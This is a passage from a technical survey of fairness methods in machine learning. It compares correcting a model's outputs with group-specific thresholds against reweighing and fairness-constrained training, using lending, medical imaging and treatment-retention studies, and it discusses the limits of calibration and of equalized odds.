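Having a score is not always enough for correction to match retraining. In their second example, Woodworth and colleagues kept the same population and trained with squared error, but allowed a linear model to use only one of the two attributes. The trained model uses the group, which is the more predictive attribute, and gives everyone in group *a* a score of 0.95 and everyone in group *b* 0.05.

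| Model | Scores | Squared error | Meets equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.0475 | No |
| Uses the job | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Uses the group, then corrected | 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | Yes |

The correction fails for the same reason as before. The score has only one value per group, so it can't distinguish between applicants once the lender removes the group's influence. A fairness condition during training would have led the model to use the job instead of the group.

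Limiting a model to one attribute is artificially strict, but every practical model has limits, partly to stop it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Woodworth and colleagues found a milder form of the same failure with a common limit on the total size of a linear model's weights. If the group matches the outcome 90% of the time and the job matches it 80% of the time, a fair model within the limit has a squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.25 after correction. They concluded that a general-purpose method has to account for fairness during training.

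A buyer might hope to detect a bad score by checking its calibration, which requires only R, A and Y. Liu and colleagues showed that a score close to the Bayes optimum must be close to calibrated in every group. For squared error, the relation is

average calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(squared error − lowest possible squared error)

In experiments on census incomes and on defendants in Broward County, ordinary training produced fairly well calibrated scores, even for attributes the model did not use.

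But this check is of little use for a derived predictor. The lender can itself repair poor calibration by replacing each score with the repayment rate of people in that group who have that score. A useless score can also be well calibrated. Liu and colleagues point out that predicting the average outcome in each group passes the test perfectly, and the model with the scores of 0.95 and 0.05 predicts exactly those averages.

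*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter condition that lets a corrected predictor match the best fair model of a given type. It uses this benchmark because nobody can, in general, learn the Bayes optimal score from a reasonable amount of data and computing time. The condition is a form of *multicalibration*, which requires that among people with the same score, the average outcome match that score in every group and in the subsets that candidate models would approve.

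Suppose one candidate model approves everyone with a steady job. In group *a*, a multicalibrated score must then be accurate both for people with steady jobs and for people without them. The score of 0.95 is too low for those with steady jobs, 99.4% of whom repay, and too high for those without, 67.9% of whom repay, so the two sets of people need different scores. According to Globus-Harris and colleagues, producing a multicalibrated score takes about as much data and computation as training one fair model. The same score can then serve many fairness conditions, and a lender can later tighten or drop a condition without retraining.

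This is a sensible standard for a seller to meet, but a buyer can't verify that the seller has met it without the features, because the buyer has to know which of its applicants have steady jobs.

### Fair training in theory

When the true probabilities of the outcome are available, training and correction can lead to the same rule. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, showed that for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the most accurate fair rule applies group-specific cutoffs to these probabilities. They then designed pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods to reach that rule.

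Suppose the best cutoff for group *a* is a repayment probability of 0.6. A post-processing method applies that cutoff directly. An in-processing method can train the model to weight approving a defaulter in group *a* 1.5 times as heavily as refusing a repayer. The model then approves someone with repayment probability p if p > 1.5(1 − p), which means p > 0.6. A preprocessing method can multiply the ratio of defaulters to repayers in group *a*'s training data by 1.5. All three approve the same people if the model learns the probabilities correctly.

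A similar result holds for predicting a quantity, such as income, under demographic parity. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proved that a method based on post-processing is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. It advises practitioners to improve ordinary regression and then adapt the result to satisfy demographic parity.

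Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that the best equalized odds predictor trained on X and A is never worse than the best correction of an unconstrained classifier's yes-or-no predictions, if errors are weighted the same way for both.

A derived predictor uses only a person's group and original prediction, so it must approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate when they share both. A trained predictor doesn't have this restriction. In the steady-job example, everyone in group *a* starts with a "yes". The job rule keeps that "yes" for 90% of the repayers and only 10% of the defaulters, which no correction of the yes-or-no prediction can do. Training can reach any error rates that correction can, and sometimes others, so the best trained predictor does at least as well as the best correction.

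Tang and Zhang note that this doesn't contradict Proposition 5.2, which concerns a Bayes optimal score, for which the two approaches tie. They also prove that any informative yes-or-no predictor can be corrected into an informative fair one. As the steady-job example shows, this requires the predictions to be informative within each group, not just across the whole population.

"Never worse" describes the best possible trained predictor, but a real training method can fall short of it in at least three ways.

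- *The type of model may be too narrow.* A correction can use separate cutoffs and chance even if the original model was linear, while a linear model trained for fairness has to stay linear. Tang and Zhang themselves showed that a model that does not use chance can satisfy equalized odds exactly only under quite restrictive conditions.
- *The best model may be too hard to find.* Woodworth and colleagues proved that approximately matching the best fair linear predictor can take exponential time in the worst case, assuming that a certain problem in logic is hard. Practical methods therefore use approximations or weaker conditions.
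- *The model may be fair only on its training data.* A flexible type of model offers many candidates, and one of them may look fair by accident. The gap on new people can therefore grow with the model's flexibility.

To deal with the last problem, Woodworth and colleagues recommended training a model under an approximate fairness condition on half the records, then fitting a derived predictor to its output on the other half. The second step chooses only four probabilities, so the number of records it needs for a given gap does not depend on the model's complexity. An organization that can retrain its model may still want to correct the result.

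They also found a weaker fairness condition for which correcting a linear score is as good as retraining it. *Equalized correlations* lets the score correlate with the group only as far as their separate correlations with the outcome imply. The linear score that meets this condition with the lowest squared error is the best ordinary linear score, rescaled and shifted by a fixed amount for each group. The lender can compute it from R, A and Y. But this only works if the ordinary score was free to use all the features, which the one-attribute model was not, and the condition does not in general guarantee equal error rates.

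### What a purchased score is likely to lack

A lender that knows only the score R and the protected attribute A can't beat the best derived predictor, however poor the score. The theoretical comparison is with someone who has the features and could train a new model. That person could probably do better than a corrected version of most purchased scores.

The seller usually keeps the features hidden, so the lender can't tell whether people with the same score have the same chance of repaying. A model that leaves out A can give the same score to people whose chances differ. Suppose nurses and plumbers both repay 70% of the time in the whole population, but in group *b* the rates are 80% and 55%. A score built without A gives both occupations 0.7. The lender can choose a different cutoff for group *b*, but no cutoff will separate its nurses from its plumbers. Sellers of credit scores in the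 United States leave A out when A is race.

The lender may also hold information that the seller never had, such as an applicant's history with the lender. It can use this to test the central premise that the score is Bayes optimal, by checking whether the extra information predicts repayment among people with the same score and group. If it does, the score isn't Bayes optimal for that lender. Finding no effect doesn't prove that the score is optimal, because some other feature might still predict repayment.

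Coarse bands cause a loss that is easier to avoid. In *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) compared a calibrated score with a *refinement* of it, a more detailed calibrated score that keeps all the original information. For the nurses and plumbers in group *b*, a refinement would replace 0.7 with 0.8 and 0.55. They proved that if a lender approves the same share of applicants on either score, the true positive rate and the share of approved applicants who repay are at least as high with the refinement, and the false positive rate is at least as low.

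Under equalized odds, losing detail about one group can make predictions less accurate for every group. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a calibrated score predicts every outcome in one group correctly but is 0.5 for everyone in the other. Equalized odds would then leave the lender with predictions no better than random guessing for both groups. A seller that rounds its scores into ten bands could avoid some of this loss by supplying the unrounded scores, without revealing its formula.

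A mismatch between the seller's target and the lender's is harder to fix. At the same FICO score, default on any account is far more common than default on a given new loan. The lender can use its own records to correct the overall level of predicted default, but it can't correct the order in which the score ranks people within a group. Someone who neglects a store card but always pays the car loan may have the same score as someone who does the reverse, and a car lender would want to approve only the first.

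The seller can also change any of this without notice. Narla notes that vendors retrain on their own schedule, and that buyers cannot see how a model was built if it is available only through an online interface. A lender that has tested how much its score leaves out would have to repeat the test for each new version.

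## What experiments show about changing data, training or outputs

In theory, an organisation that can retrain its model may do better than one that can only correct the model's outputs. How much better depends on what information a real score leaves out, which only experiments can measure. These experiments usually compare derived predictors with methods that reweight the training records and methods that train the model under a fairness constraint.

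### Reweighing the training records

*Reweighing* is one of the simplest forms of preprocessing. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, give each training record a weight that depends on the person's group *a* and outcome *y*:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. For the first lender's 200 applicants, the weights are

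| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers in group *a* | 80 | 70 | 0.875 |
| Defaulters in group *a* | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Repayers in group *b* | 60 | 70 | 1.167 |
| Defaulters in group *b* | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

After weighting, each group counts as 70 repayers and 30 defaulters, so a model trained on these records is less likely to favour group *a*. The lender can use any type of model that accepts weights.

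The formula doesn't account for the model's errors. It removes the link between group and outcome from the data, which tends to bring approval rates closer together. It doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and it has no setting to control the size of the remaining gap.

### Training under a fairness condition

*Exponentiated gradient reduction* is a widely used in-processing method. It looks for the model f with the lowest prediction loss L(f) among those whose gaps in error rates, g₁(f), g₂(f) and so on, stay within an allowed ε:

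minimize L(f) subject to |gₖ(f)| ≤ ε for every k

A lender that wants equal opportunity would proceed as follows.

1. It trains an ordinary model and measures the true positive rates, say 75% in group *a* and 50% in group *b*.
2. It puts a penalty on the gap. In practice, this means changing the weights of the training records so that refusing a repayer in group *b* costs more than before.
3. It trains a new model on the reweighted records and measures the gap again.
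4. It adjusts the penalty, which grows exponentially with the accumulated gap up to a cap, and repeats the training until further rounds bring little improvement.
5. For each new applicant, it picks one of the trained models at random and uses that model's decision.

Because of the last step, two identical applicants can get different decisions, just as they can under a randomized threshold.

Both methods require retraining, but reweighing adds only one training run, while exponentiated gradient adds many. Cruz and Hardt found that exponentiated gradient took 10 to 100 times as long to fit as the ordinary model it started from. They also had to give it 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with a minimum of 16 for other methods.

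Solving for the best thresholds usually took a few seconds. Computing the scores took most of the post-processing time, but a lender that buys its scores already has them. Changing the allowed gap later takes another few seconds, whereas the training method requires training again from the start.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Many researchers expect in-processing to be worth the extra effort. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off. Cruz and Hardt argued that two errors confounded the experiments behind such claims.

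Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a gap of 0.30 between groups. Changing its thresholds to close the gap completely lowers its accuracy to 77%. Another method produces a model with 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.05. A paper that compares the two methods only on accuracy will report that the second is better, even though it leaves part of the gap.

The comparison favored the training method, because training methods usually reach only approximate equality, while researchers normally applied thresholds to reach exact equality. With an allowed gap of 0.05, the thresholds might have reached 80%. The relaxed linear program finds the best thresholds for any gap, so the two approaches can be compared at the same gap.

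The other error is comparing methods that start from unequal base models. The competing method may have used a stronger type of model or more computing time, so its scores may predict better for reasons unrelated to its fairness technique. Applying thresholds to those same scores might have performed even better.

Cruz and Hardt deal with this error through *unprocessing*. They take the rival's scores, drop the fairness condition and choose whichever cutoff in each group gives the most correct decisions. Suppose this raises the rival's accuracy from 79% to 81%. Its scores are then weaker than the ordinary model's, and thresholds on the ordinary model should win at every gap. If accuracy instead rises to 85%, the rival's scores are stronger, and the proper comparison is with thresholds on the rival's own scores. (The ranking of two models is certain to carry over from one gap to another only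 if their scores are close to Bayes optimal, so the experiment also had to test whether it does so in practice.)

Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model. Its scores are usually close to calibrated within each group, so the cutoff that minimizes loss is about the same for every group, such as a repayment probability of 0.82 for the first lender. Unprocessing changes models trained for fairness much more. On the income data, it gave them about the same accuracy and the same large gaps as ordinary models. Fairness training seems to have mainly changed their cutoffs, with little effect on the quality of their scores.

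### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used six datasets. Five came from a 2018 US census survey, had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, and covered one prediction task each: income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving home and employment. The sixth came from a survey of medical care and had 49,075 records. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest, which makes 11 settings including the medical survey.

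The study tested 20 kinds of model. Four were ordinary: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 each combined one of these with one of five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. The study trained each kind 50 times per setting with randomly chosen options, for a total of 1,000 models in each setting.

They then unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate, ignoring fairness. They fitted thresholds to that model's scores for a range of allowed gaps, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with the 1,000 original models on new records.

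In all 11 settings, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every size of gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. The best of the other methods were exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, which is gradient boosting with a fairness condition. Both preprocessing methods did poorly. One of them, *learned fair representations*, replaces people's features with a new description designed to hide their group, and it closed the gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

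On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. For predicting commuting time and employment, the method removed correlations with race from the features before training. For predicting whether people had moved home, a different method trained models with many different penalties and selected among them. Cruz and Hardt suggest that heavier computation may have helped some fairness methods, and they cite research in which fairness conditions improved learning from unreliable labels. Chance may also explain part of the result, because the most accurate model was always a gradient boosting model, and 250 of the 300 gradient boosting models in each setting used a fairness method.

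An organisation that can train its own models should not rule out fairness methods as a source of good scores. It can pick the most accurate score first and then set the thresholds. A lender that buys one finished score cannot choose among scores, and the study does not show that correcting a mediocre score will match a better model trained for fairness.

Settings with two groups were much easier. On the income data, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups but 0.16 with two. On two other tasks, the gap with two groups was below 0.01 before any correction, so those tasks are of little use for distinguishing a good method from a bad one.

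The medical survey is also weak evidence, because it had few records and wide confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS, citing measurement bias and other flaws in the data. They could test only methods with usable public software, and they note that the theoretical counterexamples remain valid even though none of their models produced one.

The finding covers tabular data and equal error rates, and it applies only if the decision maker can use each person's group at runtime. A lender that the law bars from using this information should instead compare group-blind training with other group-blind methods.

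*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. It applies an in-processing technique to a finished model's predictions and matches ordinary in-processing almost exactly. It also shows that one can split in-processing into training for performance alone and then adjusting the predictions under the fairness condition.

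### Medical images and photographs

Images contain far more detail than census answers, so the scores of a model that uses them may be further from Bayes optimal. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models rank patients less accurately in some groups, or rank them equally well but make different errors at a shared threshold. Changing the thresholds can reduce the second kind of difference, but improving the ranking requires a better model.

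The study used 702,206 images from ten public datasets and tested 133 classifiers built on 13 existing image models. Of these classifiers, 117 detected findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study measured ranking by the area under each group's ROC curve, which does not depend on a threshold.

None of the 117 classifiers showed a statistically significant difference between races in ranking within either of the two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. At the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly between races for 107 classifiers in one hospital, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 classifiers in the other, with a median of 6. Groups with the lowest false positive rates also tended to have the lowest true positive rates, as one would expect if one group's scores were shifted relative to another's.

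Changing the training data did not remove the pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more image models, some on a race-balanced set of X-rays and some with demographic terms deleted from the accompanying reports. The 299 classifiers built from these models and from one untrained model gave the same result.

They recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining, which seems right, but they did not test a correction. Some groups might still need randomized thresholds, because two ROC curves can differ even when the areas under them are equal, and a real difference may not be statistically significant. They also cite Yang and co-authors, who found that medical imaging models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere.

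*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares its training method with ordinary training and five other training methods, but not with post-processing, which these results make the most relevant comparison. It therefore can't show whether separate thresholds would have worked as well.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, did include thresholds, with demographic parity as the condition. They used two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and two tabular datasets, and compared

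- EPO and FairBiNN, two in-processing methods
- FairBayes, which applies group-specific thresholds to an ordinary model, following Zeng and colleagues
- their own hybrid, which trains a model specifically so that thresholds will work well on it.

The table shows how much area each method's curve of accuracy against fairness covers. Larger is better.

| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | Thresholds | Hybrid |
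|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult (income) | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

At least one in-processing method beat plain thresholds on every dataset except the income data. This seems to conflict with Cruz and Hardt, although the fairness condition is different. On COMPAS, the results varied so much over the five runs that the differences may be due to chance. Thresholds were also more dependable. They did better than both in-processing methods on all four datasets by a second measure, which penalizes bad results at any setting.

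Sakata and Fukuchi avoided unequal gaps by comparing whole curves, but they did not unprocess the rival models, so unequal base models could explain the differences. Their version of FairBayes learns each group's scores from that group's records alone, which may hurt its performance on a dataset as small as COMPAS. Applying thresholds to FairBiNN's scores would have shown whether FairBiNN has a better fairness method or only better scores.

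Their hybrid transforms the features so that a small relaxation of the fairness condition recovers more accuracy. Suppose a group's cutoff would be 0.6 under strict parity and 0.5 for maximum accuracy. Allowing a gap lets the lender lower the cutoff and approve some people in between. Approving someone with a 58% chance of repaying, instead of refusing them, raises the chance of a correct decision from 42% to 58%. For someone with a 51% chance, it adds only 2 points. A small gap therefore recovers more accuracy when people in this range score close to 0.6, so the hybrid moves their scores toward it. The hybrid covered more area than plain thresholds on all four datasets, with the largest gain on CelebA. But it changes the base scores too, so this comparison has the same weakness.

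### Patient records and synthetic data

Wang and colleagues compared all three approaches on 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. The models predicted which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them extra support. Uncorrected models wrongly flagged black patients much more often than white patients. The table shows this gap in false positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

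| Model | No correction | Reweighing | Exponentiated gradient | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not tested | 19.9 |

Thresholds left the smallest gap for three model types but failed on the neural network. The pattern was similar for predictions of which patients would stay longer than 180 days. For the neural network, thresholds left a gap of 14.9 points between races and 37.2 points between age groups.

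Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores lay too close to 0 or 1 for thresholds to make much difference. This can't be the full explanation, because the second lender's correction equalized error rates using only yes-or-no predictions and random choices. A problem in how they fitted or applied the thresholds seems more likely. They left out exponentiated gradient for the network because they considered it unsuited to such models, although Cruz and Hardt used it with one.

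Reweighing was more consistent across model types, but it sometimes widened gaps in error rates. For dropout, the reported gap in false positive rates between younger and older patients rose from 5.3 to 7.5 points with gradient boosting and from 4.4 to 7.4 with the neural network. However, a ratio comparing the best and worst of three age groups improved in both cases. Reweighing can widen error-rate gaps because it doesn't target error rates.

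All three methods often narrowed a gap by raising one group's error rate, and thresholds sometimes raised the error rates for every group. The study applied the methods to the same types of model, so the base models were largely comparable. But each method left a gap of a different size, so the table shows which method came closest to equality, not which gave the best accuracy for a given gap.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) asked the same question about models trained on synthetic records. An organisation that can't release its real data may instead publish synthetic records generated under differential privacy. The noise this adds can make the models' predictions less accurate and less fair. Any correction fitted only to the synthetic records leaves the privacy guarantee intact, so whoever receives the records can use all three approaches.

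Angelozzi and Arcolezi used four tabular datasets of 5,050 to 47,621 records, three types of model and a wide range of privacy levels. Post-processing gave the most stable results. Reject option classification and the equalized odds correction of Hardt and colleagues often had the best trade-offs between fairness and performance. Reweighing also narrowed gaps reliably but often reduced performance noticeably. Exponentiated gradient kept performance close to that of uncorrected models but corrected less, so the study's plots of fairness and performance together are a better basis for comparing methods than performance alone. Every dataset had only two groups, which was the easier case in Cruz and Hardt's experiments.

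The choice of post-processing method also makes a large difference. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such methods on eight datasets, four of them medical, for a total of 17 cases when each protected attribute is counted separately.

Reject option classification narrowed gaps with little loss of performance. A method that moves a disadvantaged group's threshold until the group's true positive rate matches that of the whole population also did this. Hardt and colleagues' correction narrowed gaps considerably but reduced performance more. Another method left its target gap unchanged on average, and one widened its target gap.

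The Hardt correction reduces predictive performance more than the other methods partly because it aims for exact equality in both error rates, while they can leave larger gaps between groups. Dang and colleagues also used the version in AIF360, a free toolkit from IBM, which randomly changes yes-or-no predictions and so makes no use of a score. Even so, the correction was one of the two best methods on medical data where one outcome was very rare and the disadvantaged group was small. No method was best in every case, and correcting for one attribute sometimes widened the gap for another.

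### Several classes and combined methods

Zhang and colleagues developed an in-processing and a post-processing version of one method for tasks with several classes. In theory, both approach the best possible trade-off as the data grow. In experiments, each version generally outperformed existing methods of the same kind. The main experiments didn't compare the two kinds directly, so they don't show which is better.

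They tested combinations on two tabular datasets, one of income and one of exam results. They trained the model under a fairness condition until its gap fell below a chosen level, then applied post-processing. For demographic parity, they tried levels of 0.1 and 0.05. The combination generally performed somewhere between the two methods used alone, with slight improvements in some cases.

*FedFACT* (2025) is more favourable to combining training with post-processing. It studies models that several organisations train together without pooling their data, and argues that training can remove bias from a model's internal representation of people, while post-processing adjusts the result with little computation. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that combining the two doesn't necessarily improve the trade-off. Sakata and Fukuchi's hybrid did improve on plain thresholds, perhaps because its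 training prepares the scores for the thresholds instead of pursuing fairness separately.

Fitting thresholds after fair training can still help control the final gap. In Cruz and Hardt's study, models trained under a fairness condition varied widely in how well they met it, and fitting thresholds achieved the intended gap more precisely.

### Choosing an approach

Thresholds are the sensible default when the data is tabular, the score is accurate and the protected attribute A may be used. None of the later studies that reported a better method both compared methods at the same fairness gap and gave thresholds the same base scores. There is less evidence on images, so a team that can retrain an image model should test both retraining and thresholds, using unprocessing to compare them fairly.

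Access to the data or model can matter more than performance when choosing a method. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that in-processing gave better trade-offs than its own preprocessing method, but it points out that an organisation releasing data can correct the data before anyone else trains a model. Wang and colleagues recommend thresholds when a clinic uses a vendor's model or one that it can't easily retrain.

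| Approach | Available when the organisation has | Needed at runtime | Preferable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing and other preprocessing | Training records with A and Y, and someone to train a model on the changed data | The model's features, which need not include A | It releases data for others to use, or wants a simple first step before retraining |
| Exponentiated gradient and other in-processing | Training records with A and Y, control of the training, and time for repeated runs | The model's features, which need not include A, and sometimes chance | It can't use A in decisions, or the existing score omits information that a fair model needs |
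| Group-specific thresholds | Scores, A and Y for a sample of people | Score, A and sometimes chance | It can't retrain the model, already has an accurate score, or expects to change the allowed gap |
| Training followed by thresholds | Everything that in-processing requires, plus separate records for fitting the thresholds | The model's features, A and sometimes chance | It can retrain, and tests on its own data show a gain over thresholds alone |

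## What equal error rates do not show

The experiments on thresholds and retraining measured how much accuracy each method lost in closing a gap between groups. Closing the gap doesn't show whether the resulting decisions are fair.

### Two scenarios with identical statistics

Equalized odds depends only on how R, A and Y occur together. Hardt and colleagues call such a condition *oblivious* because it does not depend on what the features mean or how the score uses them. They constructed two scenarios to show the limits of such conditions.

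Each group contains half of the applicants. Let A be 1 for group *a* and −1 for group *b*, and let Y be 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. The repayment rate is 88% in group *a* and 12% in group *b*.

In the first scenario the lender has two features. One is ancestry, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, which reveals the group and has no other connection with repayment. The other is a record of financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus random noise. X₂ alone would satisfy equalized odds. But the most accurate score also uses the group:

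R = X₂ + A

This is profiling, since two people with the same financial record get scores two points apart because of who their ancestors were.

In the second scenario, the only feature is wealth, X₃. Repayment depends only on wealth, and group *a* is richer on average. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which does not use group membership. But this score violates equalized odds, and to satisfy that condition the lender has to use X₃ − A, which depends on group membership.

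Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that the score R, group A and repayment outcome Y have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. In both, an applicant with score r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), regardless of group.

| | Applicant in group *a* | Applicant in group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 95% | 27% |
| Score after correction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
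| First scenario: financial record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second scenario: wealth | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the first scenario the correction removes the effect of ancestry from two identical financial records, while in the second it treats a rich applicant and a much poorer one alike. The lender can't determine which is happening from any test based only on R, A and Y. Looking at the features helps little without knowing what they stand for, because the data would fit either scenario.

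Kusner and Loftus (2020) similarly point out that many different causal models can produce the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments and knowledge of the subject. Their article is included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that meeting or violating their condition doesn't prove whether a predictor is fair. They offer the condition as a way to find problems that need investigation. When a score is proprietary, outsiders often have only the score R, the protected attribute A and the outcome Y.

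Hardt and colleagues also defend the correction in the second scenario, where the score is more closely correlated with the group than repayment is (0.83 versus 0.76 in this example). The lender cannot tell exactly who will repay, and without a correction the disadvantaged group bears more of the burden of that uncertainty. The correction shifts this burden to the lender. They call this "predictive affirmative action", which seems an honest name. Deriving it from an error-rate condition won't persuade someone who opposes affirmative action in lending.

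R, A and Y also leave out the size of a loan. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* simulates two groups with the same incomes and the same approval rate, one of which asks for $50,000 more on loans of about $500,000. The equalized odds correction left a gap of $25,384 in average funding, wider than before. A correction aimed at funding closed the gap and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Whether the gap was unfair depends on why one group asked for more. If its members live where houses are expensive, equal funding would leave them with worse housing.

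### Calibration when repayment rates differ

Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, 0.9 and 0.1, and each group has 200 applicants.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 0.9 | 100, of whom 90 repay | 50, of whom 45 repay |
| Applicants who score 0.1 | 100, of whom 10 repay | 150, of whom 15 repay |
| Share who repay | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate with a cutoff of 0.5 | 90/100 = 90% | 45/60 = 75% |
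| False positive rate with a cutoff of 0.5 | 10/100 = 10% | 5/140 = 3.6% |
| Average of 1 − R among repayers | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Average of R among defaulters | 0.18 | 0.13 |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but the error rates differ. The last two rows extend error rates to the score itself. If the scores were perfect, every repayer would get 1 and every defaulter 0, so the averages in both rows would be zero.

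Calibration ties these averages together. If n people have a score of p, then np of them repay, and each repayer falls short of a perfect score by 1 − p. The other n(1 − p) default, and each defaulter exceeds a perfect score by p. Both totals are np(1 − p). Adding up over all scores, the total error among repayers equals the total error among defaulters, which is 18 in each group here. Dividing by the numbers of repayers and defaulters gives

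average error among repayers = [(1 − μ)/μ] × average error among defaulters

where μ is the share of the group who repay. The ratio is 1 in group *a* and 2.33 in group *b*. The two groups can have the same pair of averages only if both averages are zero, so only a perfect score can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when repayment rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016, and Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, gave a simpler geometric proof that uses this ratio.

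An equalized odds correction therefore changes the repayment rate among approved applicants. In the example, the correction with the fewest wrong decisions approves a random 85% of group *a*'s high scorers. In group *b*, it approves every high scorer and a random 5% of the low scorers. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 8.5%, but 90% of approved applicants repay in group *a* and only 79% in group *b*.

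How much this matters depends on who uses the output. Pleiss and colleagues worry that if a risk score of 0.6 meant different things for black and white defendants, a judge would have a reason to take race into account when reading it. A lender that automates its decisions can avoid the problem by keeping the calibrated score for pricing and forecasting, and using the derived predictor only to approve or refuse. The problem remains for anyone who sees only the decision and treats every approved applicant as equally safe.

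### Withholding information to keep calibration

Pleiss and colleagues looked for a compromise for people who need calibrated probabilities. Their method keeps calibration in both groups and equalizes only one measure of error, which can be the average error among repayers, the average error among defaulters or a weighted sum of the two.

Suppose the lender wants the average error among repayers to match. It is 0.18 in group *a* and 0.30 in group *b*, and the lender has no better score for group *b*. So it makes the score worse for group *a*. For a random share α of the group, it discards the score and substitutes the group's overall repayment rate, 0.5. Scores of 0.5 for everyone would give an average error of 0.5, so the lender needs

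α = (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.50 − 0.18) = 0.375

The new scores are still calibrated, because half of the people given 0.5 repay. But if the lender approves only applicants above 0.82, then on average, 37.5 of group *a*'s 100 high scorers lose their loans, and nobody in group *b* gains one.

The gap in average error among defaulters also grows, because group *a*'s error rises from 0.18 to 0.30 while group *b*'s stays at 0.13. Pleiss and colleagues found the same thing on census data, where equalizing the errors for men and women with high incomes widened the gap between men and women with low incomes.

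Sometimes the compromise is impossible. If group *b*'s average error among repayers were 0.55, the lender could discard every score in group *a* and still not reach 0.55. This happened with COMPAS, where the average error among people who did not reoffend was so high for black defendants that even giving every white defendant the same score would not have matched it. The compromise did little harm to the predictions in only one of three experiments, which predicted heart disease. Middle-aged and older adults in that experiment had nearly equal weighted errors to begin with.

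Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it makes predictions worse for one group and chooses at random whose information to withhold. The random choice might be fixable, but they proved that no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors unless the original scores can be improved. In most cases they advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates, which seems right given how little the compromise achieves.

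### Levelling down

In moral philosophy, the *levelling-down objection* is that making one group worse off can't be an improvement when it benefits nobody, even if it makes people more equal. If equality were all that mattered, abolishing public housing would be an acceptable way to make access to it equal. Most egalitarians avoid the objection by valuing welfare as well as equality.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard fairness methods level down by default. In its example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. The hospital first moves borderline black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point more false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap between the groups remains. The hospital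 can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this misses more cancers in white patients without catching any more in black patients.

An optimiser will often take that second step because changing an uncertain prediction loses little accuracy, and both groups contain uncertain predictions. Raising the worse-off group's rate to match the other's would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right. The usual reports don't show this result because they give only the gap between groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on income data and plotted each group separately, every fairness condition they tried raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group.

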